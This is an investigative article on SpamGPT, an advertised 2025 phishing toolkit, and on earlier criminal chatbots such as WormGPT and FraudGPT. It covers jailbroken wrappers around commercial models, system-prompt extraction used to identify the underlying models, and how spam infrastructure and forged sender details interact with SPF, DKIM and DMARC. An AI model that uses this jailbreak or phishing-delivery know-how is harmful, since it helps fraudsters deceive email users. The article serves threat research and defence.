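# SpamGPT: a 2025 spam-as-a-service platform with a built-in AI phishing assistant

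## Bulk phishing and criminal chatbots before SpamGPT, 2023 to mid-2025

SpamGPT is a criminal toolkit for sending bulk phishing emails, which impersonate a trusted sender to get passwords, money or access. Its sellers advertised it on underground forums for $5,000, and the data-security company Varonis described it in a report, *SpamGPT*, on 8 September 2025. The sellers said it combined an AI chat assistant that drafts the messages with tools for sending them, testing whether they reach the inbox and tracking the results.

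By mid-2025, criminals had been buying AI writing tools for about two years. These tools mostly helped with the wording of phishing emails, which is only one part of running a phishing campaign.

### What a bulk phishing campaign needs

Someone who wants to phish a hundred thousand people has roughly six jobs to do:

- write a message that readers will believe
- get a list of addresses
- find servers that will send the mail
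- get the mail into the inbox and not the spam folder (inbox placement)
- prepare whatever does the harm, often a fake login page or an infected file
- track which messages arrived and who opened them or clicked

Phishing kits, the ready-made software that criminals sell or rent to each other, cover some of these jobs. The email system's defenses obstruct two of the jobs, sending and inbox placement.

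Email travels between servers by a standard called SMTP (Simple Mail Transfer Protocol), and a machine that sends mail this way is an SMTP server. Receiving providers, such as Gmail or Outlook, track each sending server's behavior. Once a server has a history of spam, they refuse its mail or file it as junk. Spammers therefore want a steady supply of servers with clean records, because sending spam from a server damages its record.

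IMAP (Internet Message Access Protocol) is the standard that programs, such as a phone's mail app, use to log into a mailbox and read its messages. Spammers can use it to check where their test messages land.

SMTP on its own does nothing to check the name on a message. Anyone can put any address in the "From" line. Three later standards, which together go by the name of sender authentication, try to close that hole:

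- With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), the owner of a domain, say a bank, publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server attaches a cryptographic signature, and the receiving server checks it against a key that the domain's owner has published.
- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) ties both checks to the address the reader actually sees. It also lets the owner publish a policy for mail that fails: deliver it anyway, quarantine it or reject it.

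This gives little protection to a domain whose owner has chosen "deliver it anyway". The checks also cover only the domain, not whether its user is honest, so a fraudster who registers a lookalike domain or takes over a real company's mail account can pass all three.

### WormGPT and FraudGPT

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made fluent text nearly free to produce. OpenAI had trained it to refuse requests for phishing emails, but users soon found jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to produce what it was trained to refuse. Wrappers came next. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* describes a wrapper as a layer of software between the official model and the user. A wrapper passes requests to someone else's model under a new name and interface, and the criminal versions have a jailbreak built in.

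WormGPT was the first of these criminal chatbots to become famous. Vitaly Simonovich, a researcher at the network-security company Cato Networks, dates its first announcement on an underground forum to March 2023 and its release to June (*Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*, 2025). Most people outside the forum heard of it in July, when Daniel Kelley, who later wrote the Varonis report on SpamGPT, described it for the email-security company SlashNext. Security Boulevard also published Kelley's text as *WormGPT*.

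Kelley reported that WormGPT ran on GPT-J, an open model that the research group EleutherAI released in 2021, and that its maker had allegedly trained it further on malware-related data. The maker kept the datasets secret. Kelley's team asked WormGPT for an email that would pressure an account manager into paying a fake invoice. This is a typical case of business email compromise (BEC), in which a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment. Kelley found the email "remarkably persuasive but also strategically cunning".

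That is weak evidence, because Kelley published only one email and one opinion of it, with no human-written phishing email or ordinary ChatGPT output for comparison. When the journalist Brian Krebs's site, Krebs on Security (2023), showed the same email on 8 August, the first readers to comment thought it had all the usual warning signs.

Krebs had tracked down and interviewed WormGPT's creator, Rafael Morais, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer. Morais repeated the GPT-J claim and said about 200 customers had paid for licences, at prices between €500 and €5,000. His most useful admission was probably that WormGPT "has no difference from any other uncensored AI or even chatgpt with jailbreaks", apart from its large dataset. He also said the team had begun to block subjects such as ransomware and financial crime, and was working on blocking BEC. In late July the same seller had still been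 telling forum users that WormGPT could write malware that most antivirus programs would miss.

The service closed on the day Krebs published. According to Simonovich, its makers blamed media exposure. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a survey of the underground market by another security company, also attributes the closure to attention from law enforcement, but gives no source for this.

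FraudGPT arrived while WormGPT was still running. Rakesh Krishnan, a researcher at the security company Netenrich, found it circulating on the messaging service Telegram from 22 July 2023. The seller promised a bot for carding (fraud with stolen card details), making cracking tools and writing spear-phishing emails, which target a particular person. The seller also said it would suggest the most popular sites and services to target. The Hacker News' *New AI Tool 'FraudGPT' Emerges, Tailored for Sophisticated Attacks* (2023) gives the price as $200 a month, $1,000 for six months or $1,700 a year.

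Krishnan worked from promotional material and did not report testing the bot. The seller's claim of more than 3,000 confirmed sales and reviews, which Tech Newsday (2023) repeated ten days after the bot surfaced, is especially suspect. Even at the lowest rate, 3,000 subscriptions would have brought in $600,000.

### What the chatbots ran on and how well they wrote

The best evidence on what these services really were comes from *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an Indiana University study whose title is short for "malicious LLM applications". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.) The team collected 13,353 listings from nine underground marketplaces and forums, covering 30 November 2022 to 12 October 2023. Of these, 25 advertised criminal AI services, promoting 14 different products. The earliest dated from April 2023, and most of the growth came in July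 and August, when WormGPT and FraudGPT were in the news.

The researchers obtained nine of the 14, two as free copies and seven by paying. One seller grew suspicious and refused them. They paid for WormGPT and FraudGPT but never received access, and forum users reported similar experiences with both. The study's tests therefore include neither of the two best-known services, and at least some of their customers seem to have paid without receiving anything.

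To find out which models the nine services used, Lin and colleagues read the source code where they had it and watched network traffic where they did not. For three services they also trained a classifier to recognise a model from its output. It reached a precision and recall of 87% in cross-validation. Every one of the nine turned out to depend on someone else's AI:

- BadGPT, XXXGPT and EscapeGPT used OpenAI's GPT-3.5.
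- WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT used older OpenAI models, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, which the researchers class as uncensored.
- FreedomGPT used an uncensored version of Meta's Llama 2 that anyone could download.
- CodeGPT and MakerGPT were jailbreak prompts for sale.

This left the sellers vulnerable, and three of the nine services stopped working when OpenAI retired the Davinci models on 4 January 2024. Lin and colleagues also found 198 similar free chatbots on two public hosting sites, 174 of which ran on GPT-3.5.

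The quality of the phishing emails varied widely. The researchers gave each service five email requests, three times each, and counted how many of the answers had the right format, read easily and got past a commercial spam filter. WolfGPT had the highest success rate, at 67%. Its emails averaged about 67 words, against 196 for the other services, so they contained fewer of the words the filter looks for. Evil-GPT was next at 27%, and four of the nine services scored zero. One of those four, BadGPT, cost $120 a month, while Evil-GPT cost $10, and the researchers found no clear link between price and performance overall. The samples were small, and a filter that checks only the text is easier to get past than Gmail, which also checks the sender.

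Lin and colleagues then showed a mix of emails to people in the United States and kept 83 valid questionnaires. Participants recognised 78% of the chatbot-written phishing emails as phishing, compared with 69% of phishing emails from before the GPT-3.5 era, so the chatbots being sold did somewhat worse than ordinary criminals. Participants also mistook more than a third of the genuine emails for phishing. The chatbots likely did worse because about 77% of their emails urgently demanded account details or something similar, while most of the older ones tried to start a conversation or get the reader to open an attachment.

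This may understate what AI can do for phishing, because the models date from 2023 or earlier and the requests came from the sellers' own demonstrations. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* reports a much larger and newer experiment with 7,700 participants, in which an AI system searched the web for each person's email address and wrote to them individually. Those emails got almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing, while generic emails did equally well whether a human or a model wrote them. The gain therefore came from the personal information, which a chatbot that only produces well-written templates does not supply.

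Lin and colleagues recorded monthly prices of about €109 for WormGPT and €90 for FraudGPT. Simonovich gives €60 to €100 a month for WormGPT, and Netenrich's figure for FraudGPT is about twice that of Lin and colleagues, so prices probably changed between sellers' posts.

The study also has the only revenue estimate that does not rely on a seller's claims. The researchers identified one Bitcoin and one Ethereum address that WormGPT used, and counted 84 payments totaling $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. That is far less than FraudGPT's sales claim would imply. Oddly, payments continued for five weeks after the announced closure, and the 57 Ethereum payments averaged only about $27, less than any recorded price for the service, even though the researchers say they checked the amounts against the prices. The total could also be too low if WormGPT had other addresses.

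Researchers at the security company Sophos looked through four prominent criminal forums and found a good deal of scepticism, including accusations that some WormGPT imitators were scams. Chester Wisniewski of Sophos told Scientific American that scammers often prey on would-be scammers, beginners who run other people's scripts without understanding them.

### WormGPT as a brand name

After the original WormGPT shut down, new sellers advertised products under the same name on another forum in October 2024 and again in February 2025. The October version's Telegram channel had about 7,500 members. Simonovich bought access to both versions to see whether criminals had started training their own models.

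Both bots wrote a phishing email and a password-stealing script on request. Simonovich then got each of them to reveal its system prompt, the instructions an operator puts before every conversation. The February version's replies identified it as Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and its instructions were to ignore Grok's safety rules. The October version's instructions mentioned Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral AI. That version also gave technical details that fit Mixtral's design, such as the number of sub-networks active for each word fragment.

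A chatbot's own statement that it is Grok would be weak evidence, because models are often wrong about what they are. A leaked system prompt that names the model is better evidence, because the operator wrote it for the model and not for the customer. Simonovich claims high confidence in the Mixtral identification, but allows that the seller may also have trained the model further on criminal material. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* uses only the word "likely", and neither xAI nor Mistral answered CyberScoop's questions. The finding is consistent with Lin and colleagues' work in 2023, when all nine of the services they obtained relied on existing models.

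By June 2026, Rapid7 was calling WormGPT a generic trademark for unrestricted AI. It said the current versions shared no code with the original and were often basic wrappers around Grok or Mixtral. According to Rapid7, FraudGPT was also still on sale, but as a wrapper around jailbroken commercial models, and most buyers used it more for routine fraud than for malware. Rapid7 published no test data for these claims, so its account of what most buyers do is best treated as an informed impression.

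### How much spam AI writes

None of this measures how much real spam and phishing came from AI. Lin and colleagues found no match when they compared their chatbot emails with 71 recent phishing emails, but 71 is a tiny sample. Hao, Tran and colleagues, a team from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the email-security company Barracuda, had far more data. They presented *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (2025) at an academic conference on internet measurement, and Barracuda summarized the results in *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025).

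Nobody can tell for certain from reading an email that a model wrote it, so the team relied on when the emails were sent. They had unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025, and they assumed that humans had written nearly all of those sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They trained detectors to spot AI-written text, ran them on the early emails, and counted any hit as a mistake. This gave them an error rate they could use to interpret the hits in later months.

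The AI-written share of spam climbed steadily after ChatGPT's release and reached 51% in April 2025. The share was only 14% for BEC, the fraud that Kelley had tested WormGPT on. The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than the human ones, but were no more urgent. Some looked like reworded copies of one another, which suggests that senders were testing which variants got through. Hao told Wang (2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*) that attackers mainly use AI to improve the quality of their emails, not to change their strategy.

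The 51% is a share of spam, which includes a lot of merely unwanted advertising, not of phishing. The emails come from one company's data, with most recipients in countries where English is widely spoken. The error rate comes from text written in 2022 and may have changed if people have since begun to write more like ChatGPT. A detector also can't distinguish an email that a model wrote from one that a human drafted and a model tidied up.

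The study also cannot show which tool the spammers used. Polishing a scam email does not require a criminal chatbot, and Kelley's report had already quoted a forum user in 2023 who recommended ordinary ChatGPT for this. The study is good evidence that spammers adopted AI writing on a large scale, but it provides no evidence that they were paying for WormGPT.

### The work left to the buyer

Spammers got only text from these tools. The emails and web pages that Lin and colleagues collected had no sender addresses or links, so the researchers had to hide those details in the human-made examples to keep the comparison fair. Kelley's list of WormGPT's features includes unlimited message length, chat memory and code formatting, but nothing for delivering email. A subscriber with a finished email still had to find addresses, obtain SMTP servers with a clean record, check whether the mail was reaching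 inboxes and track who responded. SpamGPT's sellers would later offer to combine the writing and much of that other work in one interface.

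## What SpamGPT offered, as reported in September 2025

SpamGPT looked much like the software that companies use to send newsletters, with sections for writing messages, managing servers, testing delivery and reading results. Varonis illustrated its report with five screenshots and one image of the sellers' advertisement. The screenshots don't prove that the functions they show worked, and Varonis did not report trying the software. Some of the boldest claims, including guaranteed delivery to the inbox, come only from advertisements.

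### Writing the message and setting up the campaign

An operator would probably start with the AI assistant, which the advertisement called KaliGPT. One screenshot shows it in the main dashboard. According to Varonis, users could ask it for scam templates, subject lines and advice on whom to target. Varonis quoted nothing the assistant wrote, so there is no way to compare its emails with the ones Lin and colleagues tested.

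The operator would then create a campaign, pick a template and schedule when to send it. A screenshot shows the campaign dashboard, but scheduling appears only in Varonis's written description.

The campaign screen also let users set several sender identities and custom headers, the lines at the top of an email that give the sender, the subject and some technical details. Varonis published a screenshot of the header settings and warned that criminals could use them to impersonate trusted brands. Whether a receiving server would accept the forged details depends mostly on the brand's own email settings.

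### Getting servers to send from

Next, the operator needed SMTP servers. Varonis wrote that users could import SMTP accounts in bulk and run a checker that tested whether each login worked and whether the account was blocked. The checker does not appear in any of the screenshot captions. It would be useful to anyone with stolen logins, which stop working when the owner changes the password.

The most informative screenshot shows a dashboard with 20 SMTP servers for sending mail and four IMAP accounts. Varonis wrote that the interface lists "dozens" of servers, but this screenshot shows only 20. SpamGPT could reportedly rotate between them or use several at once, so a campaign of 100,000 emails would need only 5,000 from each. This makes any one server less likely to hit a sending limit, and if a provider blocks one, the other 19 can keep sending. The IMAP accounts would collect automatic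 replies and bounces (notices that an email couldn't be delivered) and show where test messages had landed.

SpamGPT apparently did not come with mail servers. The sellers instead advertised a training course in "SMTP cracking mastery", which they promised would teach buyers how to take over other people's mail servers and create an unlimited supply of accounts. Varonis introduced SpamGPT as a platform designed to compromise email servers, but the modules it described only manage servers that the operator already has. The sellers' own description is the only evidence of what the course contained.

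Criminals want other people's servers because sending spam uses up a server's good reputation. The best figures on how fast this happens are old. In *The Underground Economy of Spam*, Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues studied Cutwail, a network of infected computers rented out to spammers. In August 2010 the researchers gained access to 16 of its control servers, which held detailed records on each infected machine. About 13% of the machines were on at least one public blocklist within an hour of coming online, 46% within three hours and 90% within about 18 hours.

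A company's real mail server is worth stealing because it could probably send spam for longer than an infected computer before getting blocked. It already has a history of ordinary mail, and blocking it would also block the company's genuine messages.

Large email services have even better reputations. Varonis wrote that SpamGPT's approach involved abusing Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and SendGrid, a company that sends email for other businesses. Varonis did not say whether this came from the advertisement or whether the sellers supplied AWS and SendGrid accounts.

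The practice predates SpamGPT. Krebs on Security (2020) reported that many organisations let SendGrid's mail straight through their spam filters, which makes a hacked SendGrid customer account especially dangerous. Benenson (2026), in *SendGrid isn't emailing you about ICE or BLM, it's a phishing attack*, described phishing from hijacked SendGrid accounts that passed SPF and DKIM and benefited from the customer's good reputation. VPNCentral's *Attackers abuse Amazon SES to send phishing emails that pass security checks* summarizes Kaspersky research which found that criminals have done much the same with Amazon's email service, using leaked access keys. So Varonis's claim is plausible, but I know of no evidence tying any of these cases to SpamGPT.

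### The inbox check

Before sending to real targets, the operator could find out where the message would land. Varonis published a screenshot of the module for this and described a simple loop:

1. The operator sends a test email to the IMAP accounts.
2. The software logs into those mailboxes and looks for the email in the inbox and the spam folder.
3. If it landed in spam, the operator changes the text or switches to another server, and tests again.
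4. Once the test emails reach the inbox, the operator launches the campaign.

The loop is useful because a receiving server that accepts an email does not normally report to the sender which folder it went to. It also needs few emails. With the setup in the screenshot, testing one message from all 20 servers to all four mailboxes would take 80. Four mailboxes would be enough for one at each service the advertisement names (Gmail, Outlook, Yahoo and Microsoft 365), although Varonis does not say where the accounts were.

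A good test result does not stay reliable for long, however. A few test emails reveal little about how a provider will react to thousands of copies, and the servers' reputations start to decline once the campaign is under way. The operator also had to work out what to change, whereas TheMailer, a later kit described in *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026), rewrites blocked messages automatically.

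After the launch, SpamGPT reportedly counted how many emails it had sent, how many had arrived and how many people had opened them. A screenshot shows a page of these statistics, but the claim that they updated in real time comes from the advertising. Varonis did not explain how SpamGPT counted deliveries, and such counts can include emails that never reach an inbox. In Cutwail's records, an email counted as delivered when a mail server accepted it, which happened in about 30% of 1.7 trillion attempts. Stone-Gross and colleagues thought the true figure was probably much lower, because some of the accepted mail would have ended up in spam folders.

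### Can forged sender details defeat authentication?

Varonis wrote that forging sender details helps SpamGPT's users get past basic authentication checks, especially when the domain they impersonate does not strictly enforce SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Whether the forgery works depends mostly on how strictly the domain enforces them.

Suppose a criminal has hijacked company A's mail server and uses it to send an email in the name of bank B. Every email has two sender addresses, as Länge, Ballreich and colleagues (2026), in *From Matrix to Metrics*, explain. Mail servers use the "envelope" address when they talk to each other, and the reader usually sees only the address in the "From" line. The criminal puts A's domain on the envelope and B's domain in the From line. The receiving server then runs three checks:

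- **SPF** looks up the domain on the envelope, which is A's. The email did come from a server on A's list, so it passes. SPF ignores the From line.
- **DKIM** checks the signature. If A's server signs its outgoing mail, the signature is valid, but it is A's signature. The criminal can't sign as B without B's secret key.
- **DMARC** compares the domain that passed SPF or DKIM with the domain in the From line. One is A's and the other is B's, so the email fails.

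Putting B's domain on the envelope as well would not normally help, because A's server is not on B's SPF list. It could help if B's list were broad enough to cover A's server. Herr and Levine (2026) warn in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, the current version of the standard, that many domain owners have published extremely broad lists.

If B's DMARC policy is to quarantine or reject mail that fails the check, the failed email should not reach the inbox. Otherwise it may well get through. Custom headers do not get around this, because the From line has to name B for the forgery to work, and A's server can't prove that B approved the email.

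Even an enforced DMARC policy is a request, and the receiving provider decides whether to deliver the email. Herr and Levine advise providers not to refuse mail solely because of a "reject" policy, since mailing lists and forwarding can make legitimate emails fail. Emailexpert's *Authenticated infrastructure, failed identity* describes a phishing email, sent through SendGrid, that passed SPF, carried DKIM signatures and failed DMARC, but still reached a Gmail inbox.

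The criminal can more easily send the email in A's own name. The envelope, signature and From line can then all match, and the email passes all three checks. This works especially well for defrauding A's customers, who may be expecting an invoice from A. The criminal can also set the display name, which many mail programs show beside or instead of the address, to "Bank B". DMARC does not cover display names. Many readers won't look at the full address, which still shows A's domain.

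Many domains are still open to direct forgery. Länge and colleagues scanned 100,000 of the most popular domains daily from April to December 2025. At the start, only about 26% had a policy that consistently told recipients to quarantine or reject mail that failed DMARC checks, including mail from subdomains. Another 28% had a valid DMARC record that gave recipients no protection, and most of the rest had no record. Berezin (2026), in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, examined a list of a million domains in July 2026 and found that 46.9% of those with a DMARC record enforced it, down slightly from a month earlier. Both counts cover popular websites of every kind, and banks may well do better.

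So forged details can work against a domain that does not enforce DMARC, and they mostly fail against one that does.

### The promise of guaranteed delivery

One advertisement read, "Say goodbye to lost emails and spam folders forever," according to Information Age's *SpamGPT turns AI into phishing playbook*. Varonis inferred from the promise of guaranteed delivery that the sellers had tuned SpamGPT to get past the big providers' filters, but an advertisement is weak evidence for that.

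No seller could honestly give such a guarantee. Passing DMARC shows only that the domain's owner authorised the use of its name. Herr and Levine state that providers may still quarantine or reject a message that passes. Providers also judge the sender's reputation and the content, and they can change their filters at any time. The inbox check is another reason for doubt, as testing would have little point if delivery were guaranteed.

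Varonis mainly advised companies to enforce SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and to use AI-powered security software that can spot AI-written phishing. The first measure is sound, but it mainly makes it harder for criminals to pose as the company. If bank B enforces DMARC, its staff can still receive phishing from company A's hijacked server. The second is harder to judge because honest businesses also use AI to write emails, so signs of AI writing are not enough to identify fraud.

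Neither measure keeps a company from becoming company A. TechRadar's *'A CRM for cybercriminals'* has the most relevant advice for preventing that. It recommends multi-factor authentication on all accounts, so that a stolen password is not enough to log in.

### Which parts needed a language model

Only SpamGPT's AI assistant needed a language model. Ordinary software can check logins, rotate servers, read test mailboxes and count opened emails, and spammers had most of these functions long before ChatGPT.

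Cutwail is a good comparison. By 2010 its customers had a web interface in Russian or English where they could write templates, set custom headers and choose when a campaign would start. The software varied each email to confuse spam filters. It also ran every template through a copy of SpamAssassin, a free spam filter, and let the customer adjust the text until it passed. Stone-Gross and colleagues also found an instruction manual and a support team.

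SpamGPT's inbox check was probably better than Cutwail's, because the result of a test in a real mailbox depends on the provider's actual filter and the server's reputation as well as the text. But SpamGPT's buyers apparently had to find their own servers, while Cutwail's customers rented a network with about 121,000 machines online on an average day.

Emailexpert argued that SpamGPT mattered because it made these functions accessible, not because its technology was new. It also said that earlier botnets rarely offered professional-grade analytics, though Cutwail's detailed statistics are at least a partial counterexample. In Security Boulevard's *SpamGPT Amps Up Enterprise Email Security Threats*, Toby Lewis, global head of threat analysis at the security company Darktrace, similarly said the infrastructure behind phishing campaigns "hasn't fundamentally changed", but called the use of generative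 AI to write the content a step forward.

The history of Cutwail supports the first half of that claim, but the second half depends on what the AI was doing. The gain in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* came from adding personal details, which cost only about three cents per email. Rob Sobers, Varonis's marketing chief, told TechRadar that SpamGPT used stolen data to personalise attacks. That would be a serious advance, but the report by Varonis's researcher describes no such feature. On the evidence Varonis published, the assistant's main advantage over an ordinary chatbot was that it was in the same window as the sending tools.

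## How SpamGPT was sold and how strong the evidence about it is

Varonis found SpamGPT through its sellers' advertisements, and nearly everything published about it since is based on the same material. The main exception is Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, which looked for the sellers itself and found signs that they hadn't finished the product.

### From the forum to private chats

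Varonis said the advertisements appeared on "underground forums", and Information Age identified the source as a prominent Russian-language hacking forum. Varonis's Daniel Kelley told the magazine that sellers typically completed the deal with buyers in a private channel, such as Telegram, the messaging service Jabber or an invite-only group. Buyers could also get "ongoing support" there.

Kelley's explanation was that researchers and police watch the public forums closely, so valuable tools rarely stay there for long. Microsoft (2026) similarly reported, in an account of its action against the phishing service Tycoon 2FA, that many operators had moved to closed channels to avoid legal action. Tycoon 2FA's operator refused to sell to Microsoft's investigators and demanded a trusted intermediary.

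But private sales also suit a fraudster who has nothing to deliver, because a cheated buyer can warn fewer people. Lin and colleagues paid for both WormGPT and FraudGPT in 2023 and received neither. Kelley described where buyers went but did not report talking to any of them.

Varonis's report mentions the $5,000 price once, with no billing period. Information Age wrote that SpamGPT was advertised for "as low as" US$5,000, so there may have been more expensive packages. Some later web pages call the $5,000 a yearly fee, but neither Varonis nor Information Age supports that, and it may be a mistake that other sites copied.

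SpamGPT's $5,000 asking price was high for this market. The same amount would have bought almost three years of FraudGPT at its advertised rate of $1,700 a year. The price is not absurd, since Rapid7 found that professional-grade criminal AI systems can cost thousands of dollars, but Rapid7 also warned that fraud and rebranding make prices in this market volatile. An asking price also doesn't show that anyone paid it.

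The sales pitch was also typical. Google's threat researchers, who monitor English- and Russian-language forums, reported in November 2025 that almost every notable AI tool on sale there was advertised as helping with phishing. Many of the advertisements used the same language as ordinary software marketing.

### An unfinished product?

Information Age found a Telegram advertisement for SpamGPT, with about 11,900 views, in which the sellers promised that the "first major release" would arrive soon. The sellers also told the magazine that a "new version" was on its way. The magazine could not find any public listing for SpamGPT in September 2025.

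The first major release of a piece of software is normally version 1.0, the first that the developer considers complete. If the sellers meant it that way, Varonis's screenshots show a test version or a demonstration made for the advertising. But the phrase "new version" implies that an old one existed. Perhaps the sellers had supplied an early version to a few customers. They may also have been taking money, or just gauging interest, before they had a working product. Information Age does not give the date of the Telegram post, so the promise could be older than the forum advertisements.

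My best guess is that SpamGPT was still unfinished when Varonis reported on it, so I would be cautious about any description of it as a mature platform. It could still do harm, because unfinished software can send email.

The 11,900 views are weak evidence of demand. Varonis's report was already in the news by then, so some of the viewers were probably researchers and journalists. The missing public listing is also ambiguous, because the sellers may have moved to private channels, as Kelley said, or taken the listing down because of the publicity, or given up.

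Sources also disagree about whose software the screenshots show. Information Age described the dashboard with 20 mail servers as belonging to a SpamGPT user, which would be evidence that somebody outside the sellers' team had a copy. But the email-security company IRONSCALES wrote in *SpamGPT - When Phishing Gets a Marketing Degree* that the screenshots came from the vendor's promotional materials, in which case the sellers could have invented what the dashboard shows.

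### What was KaliGPT?

According to Information Age, the sellers claimed that the AI assistant ran on KaliGPT, among other "next-gen" models. But KaliGPT was already the name of at least one legitimate tool, which was not a model, so the claim doesn't clearly identify what the assistant ran on.

The name comes from Kali Linux, an operating system that security testers use to look for weaknesses in computer systems with the owner's permission. Dwivedi (2025) documented an open-source assistant for this work in *KaliGPT* on 11 August 2025, four weeks before Varonis's report. It is a launcher for existing models: Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT, and the downloadable models Mistral and Llama. It can also open a web-based KaliGPT hosted by OpenAI. Cyber Security News' *Kali GPT* describes a security-testing assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4. This assistant may be the web-based version.

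So even if the sellers were telling the truth, "KaliGPT" would not identify the model that wrote the emails. There are several possibilities:

- **A borrowed name.** The sellers may have picked a name that hackers would recognize and put it on unrelated software.
- **A wrapper.** SpamGPT may have passed requests to a commercial model, perhaps with a jailbreak, either directly or through one of the existing KaliGPT tools.
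- **An open-weight model.** The sellers may have run a model that anyone can download, such as Llama or Mistral, on their own computers.

The first possibility could be true alongside either of the others. The assistant in the screenshot may also have had no working model behind it.

SpamGPT is much more likely to use an existing model than one its sellers built, judging by past cases that include the nine services Lin and colleagues obtained. The sellers of Xanthorox, a newer criminal service, claimed to have an independent model, but Google found that it relied on jailbroken commercial ones. Rapid7 concluded that most criminal AI services do not appear to use original models.

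Whether SpamGPT's assistant is a wrapper or runs on an open-weight model affects how it can be stopped. A company such as OpenAI or Google can close the account behind a wrapper, but nobody can recall a model that the sellers have already downloaded. Researchers settled this question for other chatbots by obtaining and testing them, but nobody has published such a test of SpamGPT, so the public evidence doesn't settle it.

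### How well supported are the main claims?

| Claim | Public evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers advertised SpamGPT | Varonis published an image of one advertisement, and Information Age found another on Telegram | Strong |
| The interface existed | Screenshots, apparently from the sellers | Fairly strong, at least for a demonstration |
| It worked as promised | The sellers' own claims | Weak, and the delivery guarantee is not credible |
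| People bought it | Kelley's general remarks about where buyers went | Very weak |
| Criminals used it on victims | None | No public support |

IRONSCALES made a similar attempt in autumn 2025 to separate facts from sales talk. It treated the guaranteed delivery, the server-cracking course and the ability to consistently get past Gmail and Outlook as unverified, which seems right. But it also listed the AI assistant and the rotation between servers as "verified facts", which is too generous, because a picture of a chat window does not show that the chat works.

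IRONSCALES also wrote that no research team had publicly attributed a real campaign to SpamGPT, and called this "the calm before the storm". More than a year later, searches for SpamGPT by name up to December 2026 turn up no attributed campaign, arrest or takedown. No buyer's complaint has surfaced either, though buyers would probably complain in closed groups that outsiders can't read. Emailexpert wrote that there was "limited evidence" of SpamGPT campaigns, but I know of none.

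There is much clearer evidence that other phishing tools were used. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the FBI and Indonesian police had dismantled the infrastructure of the W3LL kit and detained its alleged developer. Criminals had used W3LL to steal thousands of victims' login details and attempt more than $20 million in fraud. Fadilpašić (2026) reported that Microsoft took down EvilTokens, which had hit 12,000 accounts, in September, and that two people were under arrest. Researchers can sometimes show a tool at work even without a police case, as Abnormal AI did by publishing system logs from the InboxPrime AI kit.

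The lack of reports of SpamGPT being used is some evidence that it wasn't, but not strong evidence. Investigators can often recognize a phishing kit from the fake login pages it puts online. SpamGPT, as Varonis described it, mainly sent email through other people's servers, and those emails didn't have to carry its name. A researcher without a copy of the software would struggle to tell them from other spam, so a handful of buyers could have used it without anyone making the connection.

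SpamGPT is less likely to have become a major criminal tool without being noticed. Rapid7's June 2026 survey discusses or lists a dozen criminal AI tools, but not SpamGPT. Varonis' *State of Phishing Report*, which looks ahead to 2026 and attributes a 202% rise in phishing messages over six months to AI, doesn't mention it either. This omission is weaker evidence, because much of the report's data may be older than SpamGPT.

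Rapid7 found that many services in this market are short-lived, deceptive or old products under new names. SpamGPT may likewise have dropped out of sight because its sellers abandoned it, took the money and left, or carried on under another name.

### From advertisement to "massive phishing attack"

Tech.co's *SpamGPT Is the AI Tool Fueling Massive Phishing Scams* states as fact that criminals were using the tool for massive campaigns in 2025. Its only source on SpamGPT is Varonis, which had not reported any campaigns.

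Cyber Security News ran the headline "AI-powered Attack Tool Used By Hackers For Massive Phishing Attack", but the article restates Varonis's description of the features and does not identify an attack, a victim or a hacker. Paubox described SpamGPT "according to Cyber Security News", so its account was two steps removed from the original report. Hackread's *Meet SpamGPT and MatrixPDF, AI Toolkits Driving Malware Attacks* used material shared by Varonis, including an image captioned as SpamGPT's "official advertisement".

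Someone who searched for SpamGPT would therefore find several outlets repeating one company's reading of an advertisement, which could look like independent confirmation. Tech.co and Dataconomy even cite the same study, in which 98% of business owners could not recognize every sign of phishing. That study is not evidence that anyone was using SpamGPT.

Varonis is partly responsible for this. It said clearly that it had found the tool through advertisements, and it never claimed to have seen an attack. But it often repeated the sellers' promises as if they were facts. After mentioning the guaranteed delivery, for example, Varonis wrote that the toolkit "engineers bulk email that lands in the inbox". It also claimed that one criminal could now do what used to take a team of skilled developers. A journalist in a hurry could read that as describing something already happening.

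Some outside experts also drew broad conclusions from very little evidence. Aviv Nahum, chief executive of Above Security, told Security Boulevard that SpamGPT showed email was "no longer the right battlefield to defend employees". That may be true for other reasons, but an advertisement for untested software is poor evidence for it.

### Varonis's commercial interest

Varonis had just entered the email-security business. On 2 September 2025, Varonis (2025) announced that it was buying SlashNext, the company for which Kelley had described WormGPT in 2023, and promoted SlashNext's technology as the best on the market at detecting AI-generated threats. Six days later it published the report on SpamGPT, which advised companies to use AI-powered email security and ended by inviting readers to schedule a demonstration of Varonis's products. It launched an email-security product on 8 October.

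Varonis stood to sell more if SpamGPT seemed more dangerous. So did IRONSCALES, whose article also recommends its own email-security platform, but IRONSCALES was much more open about which claims nobody had verified.

The report may still be true. Security companies watch criminal forums closely because they need to know what threats their customers may face, and few other people have the time or the access. The timing also has a possible innocent explanation, since a company that has just bought an email-security business would naturally publish more about email threats. Information Age also found the Telegram advertisement, which supports the most basic claim, that somebody was trying to sell SpamGPT.

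Varonis's commercial interest is a bigger problem for its judgment of how dangerous SpamGPT was, because outsiders could not check that judgment. Kelley's WormGPT report is a useful precedent. WormGPT was a real service, but the alarm about its writing rested on a single email. Varonis published no emails written by SpamGPT.

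## AI phishing kits after SpamGPT, October 2025 to December 2026

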